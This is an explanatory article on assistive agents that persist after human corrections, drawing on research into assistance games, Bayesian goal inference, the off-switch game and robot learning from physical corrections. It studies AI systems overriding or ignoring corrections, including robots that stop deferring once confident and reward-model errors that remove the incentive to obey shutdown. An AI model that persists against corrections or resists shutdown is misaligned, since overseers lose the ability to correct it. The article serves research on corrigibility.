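# Assistive agents that persist after human corrections

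## What counts as persisting after a correction?

An assistive agent is an artificial system that helps a person reach a goal that the person knows but the agent has to guess. It may be a robot, a program that plays a game alongside someone, or a language model that edits files and fills in web forms. A person who notices that the agent has guessed wrong can stop it, undo what it did, or tell it that it is wrong. A correction is any such signal that the agent's current course is wrong. The agent persists if it could have changed course after the correction but carries on anyway.

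Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant does not. At the start of a video on the project page, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too tall. The person breaks one block of the extra row, and the assistant then breaks the rest. Participants in the accompanying sixteen-person study commented favourably on how the assistant learned from one or two broken blocks.

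Suppose the assistant had put the block back, which it doesn't do in the video. The two cases are the same up to and including the correction, and differ only in what the assistant does next.

### The assistance game

The training method behind this assistant is based on an assistance game, a two-player model in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the person knows the goal that determines the reward, so the assistant has to infer that goal from what the person does.

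In symbols, the game has a set of states S, a set of actions Aᴴ for the human and another set Aᴿ for the assistant (R for robot). The letter θ stands for the goal, one of a set Θ of possible goals; in the building game, θ is the complete plan of the house. At each step t the players choose actions aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ, both receive the reward R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the two actions. The aim is to maximise the expected return

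J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy can use θ. The assistant's policy can use only the history hₜ, meaning all states and actions up to the present, and never θ itself.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described an early version called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Their human follows a fixed policy, good or bad, so the assistant treats the human as part of the environment to predict. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a second player who takes the assistant into account. This matters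 for corrections because a human with a fixed policy breaks a surplus block to get it out of the way, while a human who is a player may break one block and wait, because the assistant can learn from it and do the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if alone is not, in general, the best policy for the human, who may do better by giving up some immediate reward to convey information about θ.

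Both versions need an assistant with a memory. When the person breaks a block the assistant has just placed, the wall looks exactly as it did before the block was there. An assistant that goes by the current state alone will place the block again, because it is in the same state that led it to place the block the first time. Only the history differs between the two moments, so Fern and colleagues define the assistant's policy over the whole sequence of states and actions.

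### Belief over goals, Bayes' rule and β

The assistant can boil the history down to a belief, written b(θ): a probability for each goal it considers possible. Each of these candidate goals is a goal hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the belief loses nothing that matters, in the sense that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. When the human takes action aᴴ in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

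b′(θ) = b(θ) · π(aᴴ | s, θ) / Z.

Here π(aᴴ | s, θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ would take this action, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Goals that would have made the action likely become more probable, and the others become less probable. The building game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, too many to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probabilities block by block.

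The rule needs a value for π, which is to say a model of how people act. A common choice is the Boltzmann model:

π(aᴴ | s, θ) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, aᴴ; θ) ).

Q is the reward the person can expect from taking the action now and acting well from then on. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. As β approaches 0, the modelled person picks at random, and as β grows without bound, the person picks only among the best actions (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*). Fern and colleagues used the same formula in 2014, with K in place of β, as a starting estimate of a user the assistant had not yet observed.

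In the wall example, β determines how strongly a correction changes the assistant's belief. With numbers invented for illustration, the assistant considers two possible goals, walls three blocks high and walls four blocks high, and starts with a belief of 0.8 in four. The person can break a block in the fourth row or leave it alone. Following the building game's scoring rule, a right change is worth +1 and a wrong one −1; leaving the block is worth 0, and later steps do not count. Under the Boltzmann model, a person who wants three rows is then e^β times as likely to break the block as one who wants four, so each observed break multiplies the odds in favour of three rows by e^β.

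| β | Belief in four rows after one break | Expected reward for putting the block back | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | +0.60 | put it back |
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.19 | put it back |
| 3 | 0.17 | −0.67 | leave it off |

The assistant learns nothing from the break at β = 0, while at β = 3 one break settles whether the person wants three rows or four. In the table's middle row, the correction lowers the assistant's belief in four rows by 0.2, but the assistant still puts the block back because four rows still look more likely than three. A second break would lower the belief to 0.35 and change the action too. An assistant can therefore revise its belief in the right direction after a correction and still redo what the person has just undone.

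### Interruption, undo and verbal correction

Corrections reach an assistant through three channels, and they differ in how much the assistant can learn from them.

An interruption stops the assistant but, by itself, signals only that something is wrong. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents, one user asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. Since the request was unchanged, the only new information for the agent was when the user had interrupted it.

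When a person breaks a block the assistant placed or reverts its change to a program, the undo shows which piece of work was unwelcome but not what the person wanted instead. In the building game, each position can hold any of ten block types, including air, so a person who breaks a stone block may want a shorter wall or a window there.

A verbal correction can identify what the agent needs to change. In one *SWE-chat* session, the user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked, which redirected the work without changing the goal. In an example from *IHBench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, the caller interrupts the assistant as it reads back an email address to say that the company name has no hyphen. That is about as precise as a correction gets, and many are vaguer. Another *SWE-chat* user answered an agent's report of success with a screenshot of the feature still broken,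 which showed that the fix had failed but not why.

People can also correct an agent through more than one channel at once, as when a programmer in *SWE-chat* reverted the agent's committed work and asked for a completely different approach. The Minecraft assistant receives corrections only as undo actions, since players in that game can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing.

Not every interruption is a correction. A caller who says "mm-hm" while the assistant is talking wants it to continue, so it should resume where it stopped. According to *IHBench*, the GPT-family audio models it covers did this in only 7 to 31 percent of cases. A correction also does not prove that the assistant disobeyed. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people step in when an agent clicks the wrong element or gets stuck in a loop, but also when it goes against preferences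 they never stated. Some participants who sent an agent to buy toothpaste mentioned a brand only after they saw the agent going for the wrong one.

Interface designers have long wanted corrections to be easy to give. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) called for efficient ways to terminate an automated service and for "natural gestures for rejecting attempts at service". In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues listed efficient dismissal and efficient correction as separate items among 18 guidelines, eight of which they traced to Horvitz's principles. Both requirements concern how much effort a person needs to signal a correction, so a system can meet them and still persist after receiving one.

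### Uptake, persistence and relapse

Uptake means the assistant changes its later actions to do what the user asked in the correction. Saying "understood" is not enough. For example, Horvitz's scheduling helper, LookOut, used an animated character. When a user answered its offer with "not now" or "go away", the character nodded to acknowledge the reply and then disappeared. Only the disappearance was uptake, because it did what the user had asked.

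The reason for tying the definition to actions is that partial responses are common and easily pass for complete ones. *Voice Agents* (2026) separates stopping the speech, recovering the dialogue and cancelling the operation that the assistant had already set in motion. A voice assistant can fall silent at once, resume politely, and book the wrong flight all the same. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) applies an action-based measure to web agents whose users revise a request midway: the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the revised goal within k actions of the interruption. That share climbs quickly up to about ten actions and then levels off. (Strictly, a person who changes their mind falls outside the assistance game as defined above, where θ stays fixed for the whole episode. For judging uptake this hardly matters, since the old course is wrong from that moment on.)

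An assistant can also take up a correction and still handle the rest of the task badly. *IHBench* marks down a voice assistant that accepts the corrected email address and then forgets the remaining steps of the procedure it was following. That is a poor recovery, but the assistant did take up the correction.

Persistence means continuing or resuming the corrected course when there was an opportunity to change it. In the hypothetical version of the wall example, the assistant persists if it puts the removed block back. The case is harder to classify if the assistant leaves the gap but keeps adding a fourth row to the other walls. It has complied if the correction applied only to a block in that position, but it has persisted if the correction applied to walls of that height. An undo action alone rarely makes clear how broadly to interpret it, so anyone counting such cases needs a written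 rule before starting.

An assistant relapses when it complies with a correction at first but later returns to the corrected behavior. For example, it takes down the fourth row, works on the roof for a while, and then builds the row again. A measure of success within k actions cannot detect this, because an episode that reaches the goal by the sixth action counts as a success for every k of six or more, even if the assistant later rebuilds the row. Detecting a relapse requires observing the assistant after it complies.

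Some behavior can look like persistence in a recording without being persistence. For example, the assistant may not have noticed the correction. This cannot happen in the formal game, where every human action enters the history, but microphones miss words and software delivers messages late. *Voice Agents* cites work in which a model commits to an outdated request before the speaker's self-correction arrives. This fault may be serious, but fixing it means improving the channel or changing when the model commits.

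The assistant may also have had no chance to act differently. In the building game, both players choose their actions in the same step, so a block that the assistant places in the same step as the correction can't count as a response to it. The assistant's first chance to respond comes one step later. Players also have limited reach, so an assistant on the far side of the house has to walk before it can take anything down. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human move first and the robot observe that move before choosing, so the robot can respond within the same step.

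Finally, an assistant may continue for a good reason that it states. A coding agent told to stop halfway through moving a database might reply that stopping now would leave the records split between two places, and finish the move first. The assistant has to state the reason because an observer cannot credit one that never appears in the record, and someone must judge case by case whether the reason is good. The Minecraft assistant cannot use this exception because it has no action for speaking.

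All of these definitions describe behaviour and imply no motive. The assistant with β = 1 is maximising its best estimate of the person's reward when it puts the block back, so it is neither being stubborn nor pursuing a goal of its own. An assistant pursuing some other goal could leave the same record of placed and broken blocks, so telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the episode.

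## Why can an assistant that learns from a person still override that person?

As the wall example showed, an assistant can update its belief correctly after a correction and still pursue the wrong goal. How long it persists depends on how strongly it initially favoured that goal and how much evidence each correction provides. Some tasks also limit how much evidence any one action by the person can provide, so the assistant may complete the wrong goal whatever the person does.

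### Three corrections against a strong belief

Under Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two goals (the ratio of their probabilities) by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one goal than under the other. Suppose an assistant favours the wrong goal 9 to 1, and each correction is independent and three times more likely if the other goal is the right one. The odds become 9 to 3 after the first correction, 9 to 9 after the second, and 9 to 27, or 3 to 1 for the right goal, after the third. If a right guess gains the same reward over a wrong one whichever goal is right, an assistant that maximises expected reward carries on after the first correction, could go either way after the second and changes course after the third.

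Persisting after a first correction is the better policy across many people, even though it fails the person who meant that correction. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 9,000 want what the assistant expects and 1,000 want something else. Suppose 10 percent of the larger group break one of the assistant's blocks by mistake, through a slip or a misread plan, and 30 percent of the smaller group break one because the assistant has guessed wrong. The assistant then faces 900 people who broke a block by mistake and 300 who meant to, and it cannot tell them apart. Giving way at once would serve the 300 but fail the 900. If the same rates hold for later breaks, 90 people remain in each group after a second break. After a third, 9 remain who did it by mistake and 27 who meant to.

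The tipping point depends on the stakes. Suppose the assistant can also stop, with no gain or loss, and that carrying on with the wrong goal loses three times as much as carrying on with the right one gains. The assistant then breaks even on carrying on when the odds that its goal is right are 3 to 1, and the first correction already brings the odds to that level.

It also depends on the rationality parameter β. One broken block in the wall example multiplies the odds by e^β, so a factor of three corresponds to a β of about 1.1. At β = 3, a single correction overturns odds of 9 to 1. At β = 0.5 it takes five corrections, and at β = 0.1 it takes 22, so the house may well be finished before the person has made enough of them.

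All these counts assume that corrections are independent, but real corrections often aren't. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries. The person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing that arm away from an obstacle also moves it closer to the other arm. A robot that interprets each push separately infers that the person wants the bag squeezed. Their method scores the whole series of pushes together, and in their user studies people conveyed their objective best to a robot that used it.

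If the corrections are not independent, the count of three could be too high or too low. If the person has misread the plan, all three corrections may come from the same misreading, and the later ones add little evidence. If the main doubt is whether the person's hand slipped, a repeated correction should count for more than the first, because people rarely make the same slip twice.

### Confidence and the reason to defer

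A strong belief also affects whether the assistant gains anything by letting the person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with three options: carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting never leads to a worse outcome than the other two options, because the person blocks the plan only when it is harmful, but waiting can lead to a worse outcome if the person makes mistakes.

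As an invented example, suppose the plan is worth either +1 or −1 and the person follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so they judge the plan correctly 73 percent of the time. A robot that is 60 percent sure the plan is good expects 0.20 from acting at once and 0.33 from waiting for the person's decision, so it waits. At 90 percent, it expects 0.80 from acting and 0.63 from waiting, so it acts. The robot stops waiting once its confidence exceeds the person's 73 percent accuracy. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

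In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a person who gives an order at each step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. They proved that the reward-maximising robot follows every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. The evidence in the orders outweighs the robot's prior belief about the goal when the person is nearly rational, but not when the person is nearly random. They also studied a robot that ignores its prior and adopts whichever goal best explains the orders so far. If the person is noisily rational, this robot follows the first order whenever any other goal-inferring robot would, so the prior causes the other robots' extra early refusals.

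In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot became less obedient as it learned the person's goal, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best. This is good for the person as long as the robot has learned the right goal. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, argues more generally that an AI uncertain about its objective has a reason to defer to people who know more about it, but loses that reason once it has learned the objective by observing them. The outcome is worse still if the true goal is not among those the assistant considers possible, because errors in the reward model can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command, as Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

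### The inference ceiling

So far, a more rational person has always been able to correct the assistant faster. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a small building task in which being more rational stops helping. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain. The person places one, then the assistant places the last. Goal A needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, while goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns +1 and each wrong one −1. The game has no way to undo a move or interrupt the assistant, so the person can steer it only by choosing where to put their own block.

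Suppose the person wants A and puts a block at the side. That is the only good move for A, but it is also a good move for B, which has a block at the side too. The assistant interprets it literally, as the move of someone who is simply building and takes no account of what the assistant might learn. (The standard name for this kind of inference is inverse optimal control.) A perfectly rational builder with goal A places the block at the side with probability 1. A builder with goal B finds side and top equally good and chooses the side with probability ½. If b is the assistant's prior belief in A, Bayes' rule gives

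b · 1 / ( b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½ ) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the belief in A can rise no higher than 1/3. The likelihood ratio approaches 2 as β grows but never passes it, so the side block can at most lower the odds against A from 4:1 to 2:1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling.

At a belief of 1/3 in A, the assistant expects a joint reward of 0.67 from placing the last block at the side and 1.33 from placing it on top, so it places the block on top and completes B. The person could try putting their own block on top instead, but no rational builder with goal A would do that, so the assistant rules out A, adds the last block at the side, and completes B again. The same happens for any prior below 1/3, where the ceiling is under ½. A person who wants A then has no move that achieves it, even though the assistant calculated correctly.

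The general formula counts the good moves under each goal. Let b and b′ be the prior beliefs in the true goal and in its rival. Let k be the number of actions that are optimal for the true goal and m the number that are optimal for the rival, and suppose that every action in the first group also belongs to the second, so that k is at most m. As β grows without bound, the modelled person picks evenly among the optimal actions, which gives the observed action a probability of 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. Bayes' rule then gives

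(b/k) / (b/k + b′/m) = m·b / (m·b + k·b′).

In the block game, k = 1 and m = 2, so the ceiling is again 2b/(1 + b). If k and m are equal, the person's action does not change the assistant's belief. A large m helps the person, because someone with the rival goal would be unlikely to pick the one action that also suits the true goal. With k = 1, m = 10 and the same prior of 0.2, the ceiling rises to 0.71 and the assistant builds the right shape. When the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the assistant overrides the person whenever b is below k/(k + m).

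When there are more than two possible goals, the assistant discards every goal for which the person's action was not optimal and divides the prior probability of each remaining goal by its number of optimal actions. It cannot be certain of the person's goal while more than one remains.

The ceiling limits how much evidence a single action can provide. In a longer task with several such choices, each independent choice would double the odds again, and the person could eventually get their way, as in the example of the three corrections. The block game ends before that can happen because the person has only one block left.

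The values of k and m depend on which actions the modeller counts as different, and this choice affects the Boltzmann model's predictions. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Other participants had the same choice plus two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. Because the Boltzmann model treats every route as a separate option, it predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, but 41 percent did.

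The same effect would distort the ceiling. If the modeller counted the four sides of the stack as four actions, k would be 4 and m would be 5, and a prior of 0.2 would rise only to 0.24. The assistant would then override the person for any prior below 4/9. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by treating placements as one action if they differ only by a turn or a shift on the ground.

### Reading the action as a message

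The ceiling depends on the assumption that the person builds as if alone. Fernández Fisac had worked on an alternative nine years earlier, with Gates and colleagues, in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). The paper models a person who chooses actions partly to inform the robot (pedagogic) and a robot that expects this and interprets the actions accordingly (pragmatic). In its kitchen example, the person wants soup but the robot believes the person wants salad, so the person waits a turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that reads actions literally never works out that the goal is soup. The pragmatic robot works it out from the same actions, because a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

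Fisac and colleagues calculated that, with four possible recipes, the pragmatic pair would cook the right meal 97 percent of the time at β = 5, compared with 46 percent for the literal pair. At β = 1, the figures were 29 and 24 percent. These figures come from solving the model, without human participants.

Such solutions take a lot of computation because each player's best choice depends on the other's. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reach one in a single round of reasoning with four steps. The figures below again use a prior of 0.2 for goal A.

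1. Start with a person who builds as if alone. With goal A this person places the block at the side, and with goal B at the side or on top, at random.
2. Imagine a literal assistant that interprets moves by step 1. After a side block it believes in A with probability 1/3, and after a top block with probability 0. Let it choose by the Boltzmann rule with a β of its own, here 1, so that it sometimes picks the worse move. It then follows a side block with another side block 34 percent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 percent of the time.
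3. Imagine a person who knows how that assistant responds. With goal A, this person expects a joint reward of 0.68 from a side block and −0.24 from a top block, and chooses the side. With goal B, the side is worth 1.32 and the top 1.76, so this person chooses the top, which leaves the literal assistant in no doubt.
4. The real assistant interprets the move by step 3. A side block now points to goal A and a top block to goal B. As the person's β grows, the belief in A after a side block approaches 1, and the assistant places the last block at the side.

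How much this helps depends on the person's β. The table shows the belief in A after a side block, starting from the same prior of 0.2, for the version of the game where only the current step's reward counts.

| Person's β | Literal reading | Pragmatic reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

At β = 1, the extra reasoning gains almost nothing. It changes the assistant's action only when β is about 3 or higher, where the belief passes ½.

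The full guarantee needs three conditions. The signals must be disjoint, so that no action is the informing person's best choice for two different goals. The person must also be able to signal any goal without the team earning less than it would if the assistant had known the goal from the start. In the block game this holds because a person who wants B loses nothing by choosing the top. Finally, both players must be highly rational, since the proof lets both values of β grow without bound. When all three conditions hold, the result is optimal for the whole remaining game. An algorithm can check the first two in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The model also assumes that the person knows the assistant's prior belief, which a real user would have to guess from its behaviour.

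Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the signal can be fragile because it depends on the imagined assistant in step 2 making mistakes. If that assistant always took its better move, both choices would lead to B, so a person with goal A would earn zero either way and have no reason to prefer the side. Raising the imagined assistant's β from 1 to 5 shrinks the advantage of the side block from 0.92 to 0.07, so the person would need a β about 13 times as high to signal as clearly. For priors below 1/3, the required rationality grows exponentially. An imagined assistant that acts almost at random causes a different problem, because a person with goal B then gains very little by choosing the top.

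They leave open what to do when one action is the best signal for several goals. Such an action narrows the robot's belief about the goal without settling it, so this case would need a procedure with more than one step. Their analysis also excludes odd moves, such as putting a block far from the stack. They suggest that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and not act.

The two players must also settle on a convention. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Using the blue button for the blue object seems natural, but using it for the red one works just as well if both players expect it. The four-step method picks a convention by starting from the person who builds alone, and it succeeds only if real people start from the same place.

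### When people do not act to inform

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two mistakes an assistant can make. A literal assistant assumes the person is just doing the task, which is a mistake if the person is acting to inform it. A pragmatic assistant assumes the person is acting to inform it, which is a mistake if the person is just doing the task. They proved that the pragmatic assistant's mistake never leads to a better result than the literal assistant's in any game where both players share the reward. The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to an informing person, so that pair does at least as well as an informing person with a literal assistant. An informing person does at least as well with a literal assistant as a person who is just doing the task. The literal assistant is the best response to a person who is just doing the task, so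 replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot improve the result.

Their example has the same structure as the block game. A robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and must infer from a person's route whether walking on grass is too. If grass is allowed, someone who is simply walking is equally likely to take either. A literal robot that starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement therefore becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because it assumes the person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, but this certainty is unfounded if the person was only walking.

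The same can happen in the block game. Let 20 percent of people want A and 80 percent want B, let the assistant's prior match those shares, and let everyone be perfectly rational. The games then end in the right shape at these rates:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts to inform | 80% | 100% |
| Person just builds | 80% | 60% |

The literal assistant builds B every time and fails everyone who wants A. The pragmatic assistant gives everyone who signals what they want. But half of the people who want B and are just building put their block at the side, and the pragmatic assistant mistakes that for a request for A and changes course. With these numbers, the pragmatic assistant does better only if more than half of the people signal.

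Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants, who moved through a grid whose coloured tiles could be safe or cost points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot inferred rewards less accurately from people who were only playing than the literal robot did from people who were teaching. The pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when both learned from people who were teaching. The proof does not predict this second result, and the difference was not statistically significant.

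Part of the explanation is that some people don't teach even when told to. The teaching model described only 70 percent of participants better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. A mixed model predicted these participants' behaviour better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's inferences about what they were trying to teach.

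Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic strategies make a robot more responsive to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so give people more control over the outcome. This judges the assistant by whether the person can get what they want at all, rather than by how often it guesses right. The block game supports them by that standard. With a literal assistant and a prior of 0.2, a person who wants A has no move that gets it, while with a pragmatic assistant there is a move that gets each goal. But this control is of little use to someone who wants B, doesn't know the convention and happens to start at the side.

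Neither paper measures how people behave when they correct an assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by calculation alone, and Milli and Dragan used data from participants who were giving demonstrations and had no assistant to correct. Someone who has just watched an assistant go wrong has more reason to choose an informative move than someone who is showing a route. If people do choose such moves, pragmatic reading would suit corrections better than it suited those demonstrations.

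## What happens when the assistant's model of the person is wrong?

In every case so far, the assistant considered the person's real goal possible. This is true even of the inference ceiling described by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, where the assistant has the right goal on its list and still completes the wrong one. If the goal is missing from the list, no number of corrections can lead the assistant to it, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses already there. Misspecification means that the person's true goal or way of acting lies outside what the assistant's model allows, and a missing goal is one form of it.

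Bayes' rule doesn't reveal when an assistant's model of the person is wrong. Suppose the assistant considers two goals, and the person does something that has a probability of 0.3 under one and 0.1 under the other. The odds shift by a factor of three. If the probabilities were 0.0003 and 0.0001, neither goal would come close to explaining the action, but the odds would shift by the same factor, because dividing by the normalizing constant Z cancels any factor the two probabilities share. The assistant can therefore track its uncertainty about which goal is right without measuring whether any of them is.

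### A cup that should stay near the table

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm carrying a cup for someone who wants the cup kept close to the table. The robot avoids hitting the table, but its model doesn't include the possibility that a person cares about the cup's height above the table. The person pushes the arm down.

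The robot describes any path by a few numbers called features. One might be how fast the arm moves, and another how far the cup intrudes into a zone around a laptop. Each feature has a weight, and the cost of a path ξ is the weighted sum

C(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …,

where Φᵢ is a feature added up along the path and θᵢ is its weight. A goal hypothesis is then a complete set of weights, and the robot follows the cheapest path under its current estimate.

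When someone pushes the arm, the robot measures the force at its joints and bends the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push. It treats the bent path as its best guess at what the person wanted, compares the features of the two paths and changes the weights:

θ′ = θ − α · ( Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path) ).

The constant α sets the size of the step. If a push makes a feature smaller, that feature's weight goes up, and the robot keeps the feature small from then on. If distance to the table is one of the features, a downward push raises its weight, and the arm carries the cup lower for the rest of the trip.

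If the robot has no feature for what the person is correcting, the result depends on whether the push changes a feature it does have. If it doesn't, the weights stay the same, and the arm gives way under the person's hand and then returns to its old path, as it would after an accidental bump. If it does, the robot learns something false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laptop lies on the table under the path and lowering the cup raises the laptop feature from 2 to 5. With α = 0.1, the weight on avoiding the laptop drops by 0.3, so a person who wanted the cup lower has instead made the robot more likely to carry coffee over the laptop.

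The earlier *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the reverse case. A woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body, but the robot has a feature only for distance from the table, not for distance from people. Her push also brings the cup slightly closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry it lower. She now has to correct both the cup's height and the arm's distance from her, and the robot can learn only about the height.

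### Estimating whether any goal explains the push

The remedy in both papers is to stop treating the rationality parameter β as fixed. If some goal on the list explains a push well, the person looks like someone who chooses good actions, which means a high β. If no goal explains it, the person looks almost random whichever goal the robot assumes. The robot can therefore estimate β together with the weights:

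b′(θ, β) ∝ P(push | θ, β) · b(θ, β).

Bobu and colleagues call the estimated β the robot's situational confidence. It measures how well the robot's list of goals explains this input. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push, as in the wall example.

Estimating everything jointly takes too long while someone has a hand on the arm, so for corrections the robot uses a shortcut. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the push it felt. In the 2018 version the estimate is

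β̂ = k / ( 2 · ( ‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖² ) ),

where ‖u‖² is the squared size of the actual push, ‖u\*‖² is that of the gentlest one, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, here taken as seven for an arm with seven joints. As an invented example, let the actual push have a squared size of 10. If the gentlest alternative has 9, the estimate is 3.5. If it has 3, the estimate is 0.5. The woman who wants the cup away from her body pushes mostly sideways. A much lighter push straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so she probably wasn't trying to lower it.

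The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that the push concerned a feature it knows, and multiplies the weight update by p, so it learns as before when p = 1 and keeps its old weights when p = 0. To find out how β̂ relates to p, the researchers needed pushes whose purpose they knew, so they asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm once during each run and told them what to correct: the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The arm did not learn from these pushes. Afterwards the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been for robots with different sets of features.

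β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and was close to zero when it lacked that feature. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature also changed other features by more than a negligible amount, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a good deal that the person didn't intend to teach it.

### The user study

In the main experiment, 12 participants corrected the arm while it was learning. They were six women and six men aged 18 to 30 from the campus community. Ten had a technical background, and none had used this robot before. In two of the four tasks, the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers gave the robot the relevant feature in one task of each pair and withheld it in the other, so one of the four tasks was the cup example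 above.

Every participant did each task with two versions of the robot, in random order and without knowing how they worked. One version learned fully from every push, and the other learned less when confidence was low. To give everyone the same goal, the researchers showed participants the robot's wrong path and then the right one. Participants then did a practice round and two recorded rounds.

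Bobu and colleagues measured regret, which is the difference between the features of the right path and those of the path the robot took. They also added up the changes in the weights during learning, since a large total suggests that the robot kept revising its estimates.

| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower with the confidence estimate (p = 0.001) |
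| Distance travelled by the weights | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) | shorter with the confidence estimate (p = 0.0025) |

The survey results were less uniform. Participants reported less unintended learning with the confidence estimate (p = 0.0046), based on statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot." But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the robot did the task the way they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). The method spares people the side effects of a misunderstood push, but it doesn't get the robot to hold the cup lower, which is what they were pushing for.

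This is also a single study with 12 people. The 2020 paper adds tests in which people guide the arm through a whole movement, but its corrections experiment is the same one, so the two papers do not count as two confirmations.

### Low confidence and what it leaves unsolved

The robot can flag an input as unexplained when the most probable β is below a set threshold for every goal on its list. Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings. A robot handling an object together with a person could stop and ask what the person meant. A robot doing its own task near a person could dismiss the correction and carry on as planned.

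A robot that carries on is persisting by the definition used here, and in this case the designer has chosen that behavior. The person pushes the cup down, the robot can't explain the push, and it raises the cup again. This is better than also learning something false about the laptop, but the person sees only that the robot ignores them and will probably push harder. Asking the person is better if the robot can use the answer. A robot without a feature for height can't do much with "keep it lower", and neither paper gives it a way to add one. The 2020 paper lists switching to a richer set of goals when confidence is low as future work.

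The confidence estimate can itself be wrong when a feature the robot lacks varies with one it has. The researchers asked 12 people to move the cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, the estimate worked as intended and the robot had low confidence in every goal. From another, some people's routes also led away from the laptop, and from one such route the robot inferred with high confidence that it should avoid the laptop.

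The opposite error occurred when the robot did have a feature for distance to the table. That feature adds up the distance along the whole path, so the optimal path drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is a more natural movement. The robot interpreted a single demonstration of this kind as noisy and could not clearly infer a goal from it, although it inferred the right one from all 12 together. The robot could represent the goal this time, but its model of how people act was wrong. The method cannot distinguish this fault from a missing feature, even though fixing it requires a new human model rather than new features.

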